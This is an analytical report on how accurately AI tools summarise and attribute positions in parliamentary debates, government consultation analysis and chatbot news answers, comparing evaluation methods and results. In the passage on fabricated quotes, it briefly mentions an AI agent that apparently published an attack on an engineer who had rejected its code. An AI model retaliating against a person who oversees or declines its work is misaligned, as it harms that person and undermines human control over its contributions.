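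"The first proposal would ban live facial recognition in public places. Ms Berg supported it because people would stay away from protests if cameras could identify them. Mr Costa warned that small police forces lacked the resources for the extra work. The second proposal would create a public register of the AI systems that police use. Ms Duval supported it because people cannot challenge a system they have never heard of."

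Each sentence is true and names the right speaker. But because Costa's warning directly follows Berg's support for the ban, a reader will think that Costa opposes the ban and that nobody opposes the register. Checking each sentence against the transcript would find no error.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, by Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (first posted April 2026), introduces a way to check for this kind of problem. It represents a debate as a network that links each argument to the proposal or earlier argument it supports or attacks. The researchers build one network from the transcript and another from the summary, then compare how much support each proposal has in the two.

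Every proposal starts with a strength of 0.5 and every argument with 0.2. The strength of a proposal is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (support − opposition).

Two arguments on the same side, with strengths *a* and *b*, have a combined strength of *a* + *b* − *ab*, so two arguments of strength 0.2 combine to 0.36. In the invented debate, each side of a proposal has at most one argument.

| Proposal | In the debate | In the summary, as a reader would understand it |
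|---|---|---|
| Ban on facial recognition | One for, none against: 0.60 | One for, one against: 0.50 |
| Register of police systems | One for, one against: 0.50 | One for, none against: 0.60 |

The summary reverses which of the two proposals appears contested. It doesn't preserve the original balance of support for either one, so it would score 0 out of 2 on that measure.

The automated version of the check could still miss the mistake, which lies in the order of the sentences. The model that finds the links is given only two statements at a time and the title of the debate, so it has no access to that order. Costa's sentence about "the extra work" could fit either proposal when read alone, so the model might link it to the register, the ban, both or neither.

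### What the argument networks showed

Cunningham and colleagues collected 511 arguments from three debates between 2006 and 2008 and reported results for two of the debates. Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku summarised each debate. The table shows the share of proposals that passed two of the study's tests.

| Test | Debate 1: Sonnet, Haiku | Debate 2: Sonnet, Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Same balance for or against | 26%, 19% | 53%, 47% |
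| Strength within 0.1 of the original | 52%, 30% | 40%, 0% |

In the second debate, the summaries often made contested proposals look popular. One was for the European Commission and the member states to continue the "Better Regulation" programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the transcript, slightly towards opposition, but 0.89 in Haiku's summary and 0.54 in Sonnet's. Haiku's summary kept only one argument against it, while Sonnet's kept six. Sentence-level checks largely missed this flattening. In the first debate, one such check gave Haiku the better score, although Haiku's summary preserved the balance between support and opposition on fewer proposals.

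A proposal can fail the balance test because of a very small change. One with a strength of exactly 0.5 in the transcript fails if its strength in the summary is 0.51, so a score of 26% doesn't mean that the other 74% switched from opposition to support. In the first debate, at least a quarter of the proposals in Sonnet's summary failed the test although their strength had changed by no more than 0.1.

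Some of the apparent rise in support may also come from how the researchers built the networks. They let sentences in a summary support each other, whereas a speaker in a transcript can support only earlier arguments. An unopposed argument's strength is 0.2 + 0.8 × its support. Suppose two sentences agree with each other and both back a proposal. In the transcript network, the later sentence raises the earlier one to 0.36, their combined support for the proposal is about 0.49, and the proposal reaches 0.74. In the summary network, the two sentences keep raising each other until both they and the proposal are close to 1.

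This could explain some of Haiku's high scores, which were between 0.82 and 1.00 for seven proposals that scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the transcript. It can't explain the missing objections to Better Regulation, which anyone can see by comparing the two summaries. The researchers varied the starting strength of the arguments and got similar results, but that doesn't test the effect of letting sentences support each other. Applying the same rule to both networks would test that effect.

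The links between arguments are the weakest part of the method. Three people with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. Two of them judged each pair, agreeing 76.6% of the time, and the third settled the disagreements. Claude Haiku 4.5, which built the networks, matched the final labels for 68% of pairs, and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 74%.

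Some of Haiku's links are doubtful because it apparently misplaced arguments, the error the method is supposed to detect. It counted one sentence as support for the Better Regulation programme, but the sentence said that isolation was not an option and that the EU needed growth and jobs, and didn't mention the programme. It also counted a complaint about governments' hesitation over energy and industrial policy as an attack on the programme.

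People have therefore confirmed parts of both tests, namely the extraction of points from speeches and, less convincingly, the links between arguments. Neither study had a human baseline or asked people to judge whether the finished summaries were fair to the speakers. The members would be good judges of part of this, since each could mark the sentences under their own name that they would not endorse.

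## Government trials that compared AI with human analysts

Several governments have tested AI against their own staff, mostly to see whether it could save time on consultations. The AI's performance ranged from far worse than people's to slightly better. The trials used different models and different comparisons, some of which favoured the AI from the start.

### A blind test in Australia

In early 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a five-week trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. Meta's model Llama 2 summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, with instructions to focus on references to ASIC and explain what they meant. ASIC staff also summarised submissions, with the same instructions, according to Riotact (2024).

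Five ASIC employees then marked the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 (81%) and the model's scored 35 (47%). The model did worse on every criterion. The assessors said its output was sometimes "wordy and pointless", and found false information, missing key points and "strange choices about what to highlight". They thought such summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to check the facts.

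ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, described the summaries to a Senate committee: "It wasn't misleading, but it was bland." However, AWS said in its draft report that some of them contained misleading information.

The trial had weaknesses. AWS spent only a week adjusting the model and its instructions. Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected the trial involved AI, which may have affected their marks. It is also unclear how many summaries they marked. FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* cites testimony that around 50 submissions went into the model, but 75 points from five assessors is only 15 each, so they may have marked just a few summaries.

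Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so its score is outdated. The trial's design is still worth copying because people and the model did the same task separately, and the assessors did not know whose work they were reading.

### How Consult sorts responses

The UK's Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team that builds software for civil servants, has a tool called Consult. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation had six open questions and more than 2,000 responses. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* (Say, 2025).

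Consult first looks for common themes across all the answers to a question. It produces a long list, condenses it and adds example responses for each theme. Four Scottish officials read both lists and asked the engineers to merge, split, add or reword themes. For instance, they split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one theme for each characteristic. They repeated this until everyone approved the list.

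A language model then assigns themes from the approved list to each response. Six officials split up the responses and checked the assigned themes. They saw each response next to the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and could change them.

Makinson and colleagues measured agreement with an F1 score, which here compares the themes that Consult and the officials chose. Suppose a respondent writes, "Only doctors and nurses should inject fillers, nobody under 18 should get them, and inspectors should visit every clinic." Consult ticks "medical qualifications" and "age limit", and the official adds "inspections". Both of Consult's themes are right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3:

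F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

The average over all responses was 0.76, which Makinson and colleagues consider good. The officials changed nothing in 60% of responses. If those all scored 1, the other 40% must have averaged about 0.4. A response would score 0.4 if Consult ticked two themes, the official chose three, and only one was the same. So the officials accepted most of Consult's answers, but when they disagreed with one, they often changed a lot of it. (This calculation is approximate, because responses without any themes count towards the 60% but not towards the average.)

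Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than the exact counts, and that the corrections hardly affected it. But their illustration shows that on the second question, the corrections reduced Consult's most common theme from 318 responses to 250 and raised the next from 277 to 329, so a minister who asked for the public's main point would have received a different answer. On four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

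Consult also rarely labelled responses as falling outside the list. It used the label "other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "other", they also removed Consult's label "no reason given". In those cases Consult had recorded no clear reason, but the official usually saw one. The problem was partly due to the list. The officials later found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes, and they wished they had trusted it more.

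### Agreement after seeing the answer

The officials saw the themes Consult had ticked before they had formed their own view, and they spent a median of 23 seconds on each response. Their agreement shows that they found most of the answers acceptable, but not that they would have chosen the same themes on their own. BBC News' *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* reported "nearly identical" results compared with "humans set the same task", but nobody had done the task without seeing Consult's answers.

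The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives some idea of how much this matters. The department built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI. In blind tests of the tool, people analysed the responses without seeing its answers. In live tests, they started from its answers and corrected them.

| Task | People worked separately | People corrected the tool |
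|---|---|---|
| Finding themes (share of people's themes that the tool found) | 75% | 90% |
| Assigning themes to responses (F1) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The tests used different consultation questions, which may explain some of the rise from 0.75 to 0.93. But the rise is too large to treat scores from the two designs as comparable. Google, whose models the tool uses, advertises "up to 90% accuracy" with the note "various measures used", so readers can't tell which design the figure comes from.

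The department also reports that the tool and people agreed on more than 92% of individual labels. High agreement is easier to reach than a high F1 score, which was 0.75 here, because most themes don't apply to most responses. If two themes on a list of 15 apply, a tool that selects none would still agree with a person on 13 of the 15, or 87%, but its F1 score would be zero.

Consult seems to have done better than people in its largest test. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (August 2025) covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 when compared with each other.

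But both reviewers in each pair had started from Consult's answers, so they would probably agree with Consult more than with each other even if the tool were mediocre. Suppose two reviewers each independently change a fifth of the answers. Consult then matches each of them on 80% of responses, but both reviewers leave the answer alone on only 64%. Unless they often make identical changes, they will agree with each other less than with Consult. The two scores also came from different phases of the test, and officials gave feedback on the themes in between.

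Reviewers also checked responses that a campaign had collected on its own website. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, slightly less than the 0.48 the two reviewers scored against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls these findings encouraging but does not explain the increase, which could have come from clearer themes or from a reviewer who accepted more of what they saw.

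The Department for Transport has a better case that its tool does this task as well as people. On the questions where two people had analysed the same responses, the tool generally agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with each other. That is good evidence, provided those people had not seen the tool's answers first.

### Sorting responses and writing about them

Consult's F1 scores measure how well it sorts responses, whereas ASIC's assessors graded written summaries. The gap between 47% in Australia and 0.76 in Scotland therefore doesn't show how much AI improved in a year.

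As with Canada's pipeline, a response can be assigned the right theme and still have its position misstated in the final report. According to *Consult*, the public record of the tool published by the science ministry (DSIT), the tool provides only a guide to the responses and civil servants write the report, so the tool's F1 score does not measure the report's accuracy.

Sorting also gets harder when the model has to find the themes itself, because it can't assign anyone a theme that it missed. The Department for Transport cites an earlier experiment in which models assigned themes that a model had written. The best F1 score, measured against an analysis that people had done from start to finish, was 0.45.

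### Counting supporters and opponents in New Zealand

In November 2024, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation asked for views on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, which would set out principles for good regulation and create a board to check laws against them. A consultancy called Public Voice used a language model to classify all 22,821 submissions by the submitter's position on the bill, according to the ministry's *Summary of Submissions* (2025).

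| Stance | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 20,108 | 88.1% |
| Partially support | 39 | 0.2% |
| Support | 37 | 0.2% |
| Unclear | 2,637 | 11.6% |

Ministry staff analysed 939 submissions by hand to collect people's reasons, not to check the model. They chose every submission from an organisation or a Māori tribal group and every one longer than 10,000 characters, except for 605 that reused someone else's text. This sample contained about a third of all the text, but it can't provide an error rate for the short letters that most individuals sent. The summary could also be missing reasons that appeared only in short letters.

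To check the model, staff classified a separate sample, and Public Voice refined the model until its results "closely matched" the staff's. The ministry does not report the size of that sample or the rate of agreement. Even a high rate could overstate the model's accuracy, as in Imbue's test, unless staff also tested the model on new submissions.

The ministry later released the instructions in response to an *Official information request* (2025). The model had to count "support if changes made" as partial support, but "unless X changes, I don't want the Bill to pass" as opposition. Someone who wanted the bill to recognise the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown, might have written either "I'd support it if it recognised the Treaty" or "I don't want it to pass unless it recognises the Treaty". The ministry would have counted the first as partial support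 and the second as opposition, even though both set the same condition.

Other instructions conflicted. Rejecting a key part of the bill counted as opposition, but disagreeing with parts of it without opposing all of it counted as unclear. A person who wrote only that regulation was fine and nothing needed to change also counted as an opponent. That is a reasonable guess, but the person hadn't mentioned the bill. The ministry's staff designed these rules, and a clerk who followed them would have misattributed the same positions.

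The ministry's main finding probably holds, because 79% of submissions would still be opposed even if a tenth of the "oppose" labels were wrong. The number of supporters is much less certain because it is so small. If only one in 200 of the people counted as opponents really supported the bill with conditions, the total for full and partial support would rise from 76 to about 177.

The ministry could have had people do all the sorting. In RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025), the law lecturer Eddie Clark points out that staff handled more than 100,000 submissions on a 2021 bill before such tools were widely available. Nelson's city council used AI for the first draft of a report on 1,505 submissions, but staff and elected members also read every one.

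### Newer trials and their safeguards

Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of three language models on public consultations, run with New Zealand's ministries for business, education and primary industries. Najera and colleagues showed that models can find very different arguments in the same comments, so it is useful to test several. But a ministry also needs officials to do the same work if it wants to learn whether even the best model matches them.

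The Australian government used AI to analyse responses to a consultation on how to regulate AI in high-risk settings. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that, as safeguards, officials read every submission, removed identifying details and let respondents opt out. They also checked the AI's output against the original submissions and compared it with an analysis done without AI. That comparison could have produced an error rate, but the OECD's entry doesn't give one.

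The entry lists "inaccurate or overly general AI outputs" as a risk. Checking outputs against the original submissions works better for catching inaccuracy than overgeneralization. An official can find the submission that contradicts a false sentence, but a general one such as "respondents stressed the importance of safety" will have support in hundreds of submissions, even if a minister learns little from it about what respondents wanted.

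The newest of these trials measured time more carefully than accuracy. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), by the UK housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital, covers PlanAI, a tool that summarises comments on local development plans. In the first trial, PlanAI cut the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more planning authorities then tried it and reported efficiency gains of around 90%, although preparing the data and repeating the analysis took some of them two to three weeks.

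Officials in Greenwich, one of the five, found that PlanAI had linked some comments to the wrong policies. At first, some of its reports also did not distinguish issues raised by many people from issues raised by few. The team fixed this by changing the tool's settings. About 5% of respondents in a Cambridge consultation opted out of AI summaries, and officials analysed their comments by hand.

None of these governments appears to have published a blind comparison between its staff and a 2026 model. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* still cites the Scottish results. The team is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

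### Worse than people, equal or better?

The trials used four kinds of comparison, which support different conclusions.

| Comparison | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| People correct the tool's answers | Consult in Scotland | How much staff want to change |
| Two people separately correct the same answers | Consult on disability benefits | How much their corrections differ |
| People and the tool work separately | Department for Transport's blind tests | Whether the tool gives the answers people would give |
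| Assessors mark both without knowing the author | ASIC | Whose work is better by the assessors' criteria |

Only the last of these can show that AI does better than people. The other three treat a person's answer as correct, so the tool loses marks whenever it finds something that person missed. To show that a tool is equal to people, a government also needs at least two people who work separately, and it should decide in advance how small a difference counts as equal. Makinson and colleagues compare Consult's score of 0.76 in Scotland with the 0.81 that two reviewers scored against each other in an earlier test of Consult, but the scores come from different consultations, and one may have been harder to sort.

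ASIC's assessors could judge which summary was more useful, but they had to rely on the submission to know what its writer meant. The writers would be better judges of that. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) describes a tool built by Greater Cambridge's planners that summarises each comment as the person submits it and lets them amend the summary before it goes to the councils. If the planners published how often people made changes, and what they changed, this would give an error rate for attributed summaries that doesn't depend on an official's reading. The rate would probably be too low, since some people will accept a poor summary to save time. To estimate by how much, the planners could show some people a summary written by an official instead, without saying who wrote it, and compare how often people changed each kind.

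## AI assistants reporting what officials and politicians said

Officials can check a consultation tool's output before they publish anything, but a chatbot's answer goes straight to the person who asked. Someone who wonders why Donald Trump wants to buy Greenland may read only ChatGPT's answer. The assistant usually searches the web, chooses a few pages and summarises them. It can misreport a position, credit it to the wrong person or cite a page that doesn't contain it.

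The best evidence on how often this happens comes from broadcasters. In February 2025, the BBC published a test of four assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and Perplexity. As Laura Hazard Owen (2025) reports for Nieman Lab, the BBC gave the assistants access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics then judged the answers and found significant problems in 51% of them. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

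The BBC then ran a much larger test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the figures published in October 2025, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

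### What 271 journalists found

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, every broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free version of each assistant. Four broadcasters asked in English and the others translated the questions. 271 journalists judged 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They counted a problem as significant if it materially affected the answer, such as an error that could mislead a reader.

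The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The table shows this share for each assistant. The last column includes only answers with a direct quotation.

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Opinion and fact | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 6% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 8% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 6% | 11% |

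Gemini's answers raise the averages a lot. Without them, about 34% of answers have a significant problem, and the share with significant sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%. A sourcing problem means the cited page doesn't support the claim or the answer has no link to a specific page, but the claim may still be right. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers.

No category in the study measures misattribution alone. The closest is "opinion and fact", which covers answers that presented an opinion as a fact or credited it to the wrong person. But the journalists could also record a misattribution as a problem with accuracy, sourcing or quotations. The 45% therefore far overestimates how often assistants misattribute positions, and the 6% for opinion and fact may underestimate it. In the same study, 15% of the answers that drew on a participating broadcaster's content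 misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, including in quotations.

### The answer beside the source

The EBU published many of the faulty answers along with what the sources said. Three of these answers concern the position of a named person or body.

| Assistant and subject | In the answer | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, on whether Türkiye is in the EU | Membership criteria "remain unmet" (no speaker named) | The European Parliament: the criteria "are not up for negotiation" |
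| Perplexity, on a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors | Union leader Sharon Graham: members cannot withstand "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation" | Graham: members can't afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation" |
| ChatGPT, on Ukraine's minerals deal | President Volodymyr Zelensky called it "balanced and fair" | Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, called it that |

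The first answer reported the Parliament's refusal to bargain over the criteria as an assessment that Türkiye has not met them. The Parliament may well hold both views, but only the refusal to bargain is a position on how the EU should negotiate.

Perplexity replaced "mitigation" in Graham's words with "compensation". Mitigation could include a slower cut or another job at the same pay, while compensation suggests money, so a reader could conclude that the union would settle for a payout. The same answer contained two more quotations, one attributed to the union and one to the city council, that the BBC's reviewer could not find anywhere.

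ChatGPT accurately reported a minister's words about the minerals deal but attributed them to Zelensky, although the page it cited named the minister. The error matters even if Zelensky agreed with her, because a president's endorsement carries more weight than a minister's.

Assistants also attributed views to broadcasters that had only reported them. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT", argue that the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán has undermined democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, objected that it had never criticised him. Copilot made a different mistake by presenting the White House's explanation of its tariff calculations as fact, though several economists had disputed that explanation.

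Shortening could cause both mistakes. News reports often attribute a claim to two sources, as in "SVT reports that critics say Orbán has weakened the courts". If a summary leaves out the critics, the view seems to be SVT's, and if it leaves out both sources, it presents the view as fact.

In another answer, Perplexity inferred a position from silence. Georgia's public broadcaster asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about this on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made one. An AI summary could similarly report that a party opposes a bill when the party has said nothing about it.

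An AI assistant can also misreport a source while saying something true. ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and cited an article by the Swiss broadcaster SRF. The article says that the EU is reluctant to criticise Hungary. The EU could have done both, since it has several institutions and the dispute has lasted years, but ChatGPT still misrepresented the article.

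### What the 45% depends on

The results depended heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding problems with sourcing, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" was also among the highest, at 40%. A test with more questions about contested politics would probably have produced a higher overall rate.

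The broadcasters started from what audiences had searched for and kept the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. They did not choose questions to make the assistants fail. Because the questions had to be chosen well in advance, they left out many fast-changing stories, which the assistants are known to handle poorly.

Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would add. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, typically by writing "according to" a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU thinks Gemini may have been responding to the request, in which case its 72% rate of sourcing problems overstates what most users would see. But many of the broadcasters normally try to block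 the assistants from their sites and lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants may have worse sources in everyday use.

The journalists judged answers about their own employers' reporting, so they knew the coverage and could spot small changes. For example, Spain's RTVE noticed that ChatGPT had described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The journalists also had a reason to be strict, because their employers want regulators to act and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. CBC/Radio-Canada was among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI.

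The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. Some reviewers may have judged more strictly than others, which could explain part of this range, but so could differences in language and in the available sources. The study was not designed to separate these causes, and it does not report how often journalists who judged the same answer agreed. Project teams rechecked every problem that a reviewer had called significant, but the published method describes no similar check of the answers that reviewers had passed. The rechecking would therefore have removed more false alarms than it added missed errors.

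The study also had no human baseline. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make such errors, but argues that they have procedures for correcting them. That is a good argument about accountability, but it doesn't show that the assistants make more errors than journalists do. The broadcasters could test this with a blind comparison like the one at Australia's financial regulator. Journalists would answer the same 30 questions, and another broadcaster's staff would judge all the answers.

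### Signs of improvement, and two tests from 2026

The BBC took part in both rounds, so its results give a rough idea of the trend. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact, the problem that matters most for attribution, fell from 12% to 3%, the largest relative improvement.

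The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may have made the improvement look smaller. But the second round probably had fewer questions about fast-changing stories, which may have made the improvement look larger.

All of these models are now old. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the second round and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the report came out.

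In a newer test, before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Among more than 3,000 guides, the Post found one from ChatGPT that listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist and one from Claude that wrongly listed local Wyoming politicians as candidates for federal office. The test covered names and races rather than policy positions, but a voter who gets the wrong list of candidates will look up the wrong people's positions.

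*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) correctly reports that the chatbots in this test failed to name an address's congressional district 48% of the time, and adds that the districts they did name were wrong 22% of the time. But its subheading wrongly calls the first figure "a nearly 48-percent error rate". On these numbers, 48% of the guides named no district and about 11% named a wrong one (0.52 × 0.22). The subheading makes the result sound worse than it was, because a voter given a wrong district is less likely to look elsewhere than a voter given none.

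The other test compared chatbots with search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Repeating a false story is a different error from misattributing a position, so this result can't replace the missing human baseline. But it suggests that the kind of product matters, and the EBU's study left out Google's AI summaries because Google often showed none for the study's news questions.

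### Words inside quotation marks

Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU's study that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with a quotation, and 40% had either a significant or a minor one. Some of the minor problems may come from translation, since most of the broadcasters worked in languages other than English and a translated quotation can't match the original word for word.

The later study's 12% is not directly comparable to the 13% in the BBC's first study, because the BBC counted quotations and the later study counted answers. An answer with several quotations has several chances to be wrong. If every answer had four quotations, each with an independent 3% chance of a significant error, about 11% of answers (1 − 0.97⁴) would contain at least one error.

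An altered quotation does more harm than a loose paraphrase because readers take quoted words to be the speaker's own. When a summary paraphrases a union as opposing deep pay cuts, readers know that the summariser chose the phrase. They have no reason to assume this about a quotation, so they may hold the speaker to a substituted word like "compensation". Other writers can also copy a quotation without feeling any need to check what it means.

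One of the invented quotations came from ChatGPT, which told Radio-Canada that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described Trump's measures as a "stupid trade war". He actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thinks ChatGPT's mistake probably came from those reports. If so, the model turned a fair paraphrase into a direct quotation.

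Invented quotations have also reached published journalism. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an attack on him. Futurism reports that Shambaugh pointed out he had never said the words the story attributed to him. Two days later, the site replaced the story with an *Editor's Note* (2026), in which it admitted to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". The editor had reviewed recent work and found no other cases.

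Ars Technica dismissed the reporter. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he said he had been working with a fever and had used an experimental AI tool to extract "relevant verbatim source material", so he had wanted it to copy Shambaugh's words, not summarise them. Searching the source for each quotation would have exposed the problem in minutes. Ars Technica's policy required clear labels on AI-generated material, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, but the reporter believed the words were Shambaugh's and so had no reason to label them.

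A single case can't show whether AI has made invented quotations more common, but this one shows how publication makes them easier to correct. Shambaugh could read the story, object and get it withdrawn within two days. When ChatGPT credited the minister's words to Zelensky, only the person who had asked saw the answer. Politicians and their press offices can't correct answers they don't see.

### How many people see the error, and how many check it

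Advanced Television cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of people used a chatbot for news in 2026, up from about 7% a year earlier. Estimates for elections vary widely. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey that found 8% of US voters had. The pollsters may have asked about different periods or kinds of information. Until someone explains the gap, any estimate of how far chatbots spread a misreported position will be very uncertain.

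It is also unclear whether all these people would see the same error. In the EBU's study, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all made the same mistake of naming Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. But when two broadcasters asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, each received an answer that made its own region his main target. Radio-Canada's answer, from ChatGPT, was that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while the answer Belgium's VRT received from Perplexity was that his main target was the European Union. The answers may have differed because each broadcaster had asked for its own coverage.

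Source links protect only the readers who follow them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that just one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Following a link isn't always enough, since some of the EBU's reviewers needed several hours to check a single answer.

Many people see little reason to check AI summaries. In BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. These answers measure general trust, and don't show whether a misreported position changes anyone's opinion of the policy. Errors may also reduce trust in the source, since 42% of adults in the same research said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

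## Standards and tests for faithful attribution

A person or program checking a summary needs a rule for deciding when it is wrong, and the same summary can pass under one rule but fail under another. Computer scientists usually ask whether the source supports every statement in the summary. Courts and editors ask whether a change of wording altered the meaning. Some researchers ask the people summarised, or people like them, whether they accept the summary.

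### Does the source support every statement?

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a precise version of the support standard, called **Attributable to Identified Sources**. A sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to this source," followed by the sentence. The system must also identify the passages it relied on. The claim doesn't have to be true. If a trade union forecasts that AI will abolish a million jobs, a summary that attributes the forecast to the union passes, even if the forecast is doubtful.

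Readers have to apply the test to what a sentence means in its context. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the answer is "he was 25 years old", readers should check the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album was released. They would find the misplaced argument in the invented debate on police technology the same way. In context, Mr Costa's complaint about "the extra work" seems to be about the ban on facial recognition, and the transcript does not support that reading.

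Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators and had five of them judge each text. The annotators first decided whether they could understand the text without the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. They then answered yes or no on whether the source supported everything in the text, so a text with one unsupported detail failed.

### Why "may" doesn't support "will"

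Software that automates this check often tests for **entailment**. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) uses the linguist Laurence Horn's scale, which runs from "certain" through "likely" to "possible". Each word entails the weaker ones after it but not the stronger ones before it, since a certain event is also possible but a possible event may be very unlikely. "Will" therefore entails "may", but not the reverse.

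Suppose an association writes, "Audits may prevent accidents. The government should require them for every large model, if Parliament pays the auditors. Companies should not audit themselves." The table shows whether each of five possible summaries passes a test of strict entailment.

| Summary | Change | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits will prevent accidents. | Strengthening | No |
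| The government should require audits for every AI model, if Parliament pays. | Strengthening | No |
| The government should require audits for every large model. | Omission of the condition | No |
| The government should require audits for some large models, if Parliament pays. | Softening | Yes |
| Audits may prevent accidents, and the government should require them for every large model, if Parliament pays. | Omission of the last point | Yes |

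A summary that drops the condition fails the entailment test, because an association that wants audits only if Parliament pays for them has not asked for them unconditionally. A summary that drops the whole point about companies passes, since the rest is still accurate. Rashkin and colleagues are stricter about omissions, and their guidelines instruct annotators to fail a text that is "missing important context". But an annotator who checks a summary sentence by sentence may never look for a speaker it doesn't mention.

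Entailment tests too easily pass summaries that soften a claim, because entailment doesn't account for what readers infer from a writer's choice of words. "Audits may prevent accidents" follows from "audits will prevent accidents", but someone who reads "may" will assume that the speaker had doubts.

A checker also has to recognise which sense of a word applies. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the example "Bob must be home early", where "must" expresses certainty. In "developers must publish safety tests", it expresses a demand, and a checker that read it as certainty would accept "developers publish safety tests" as a faithful summary.

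### How many errors do the checkers catch?

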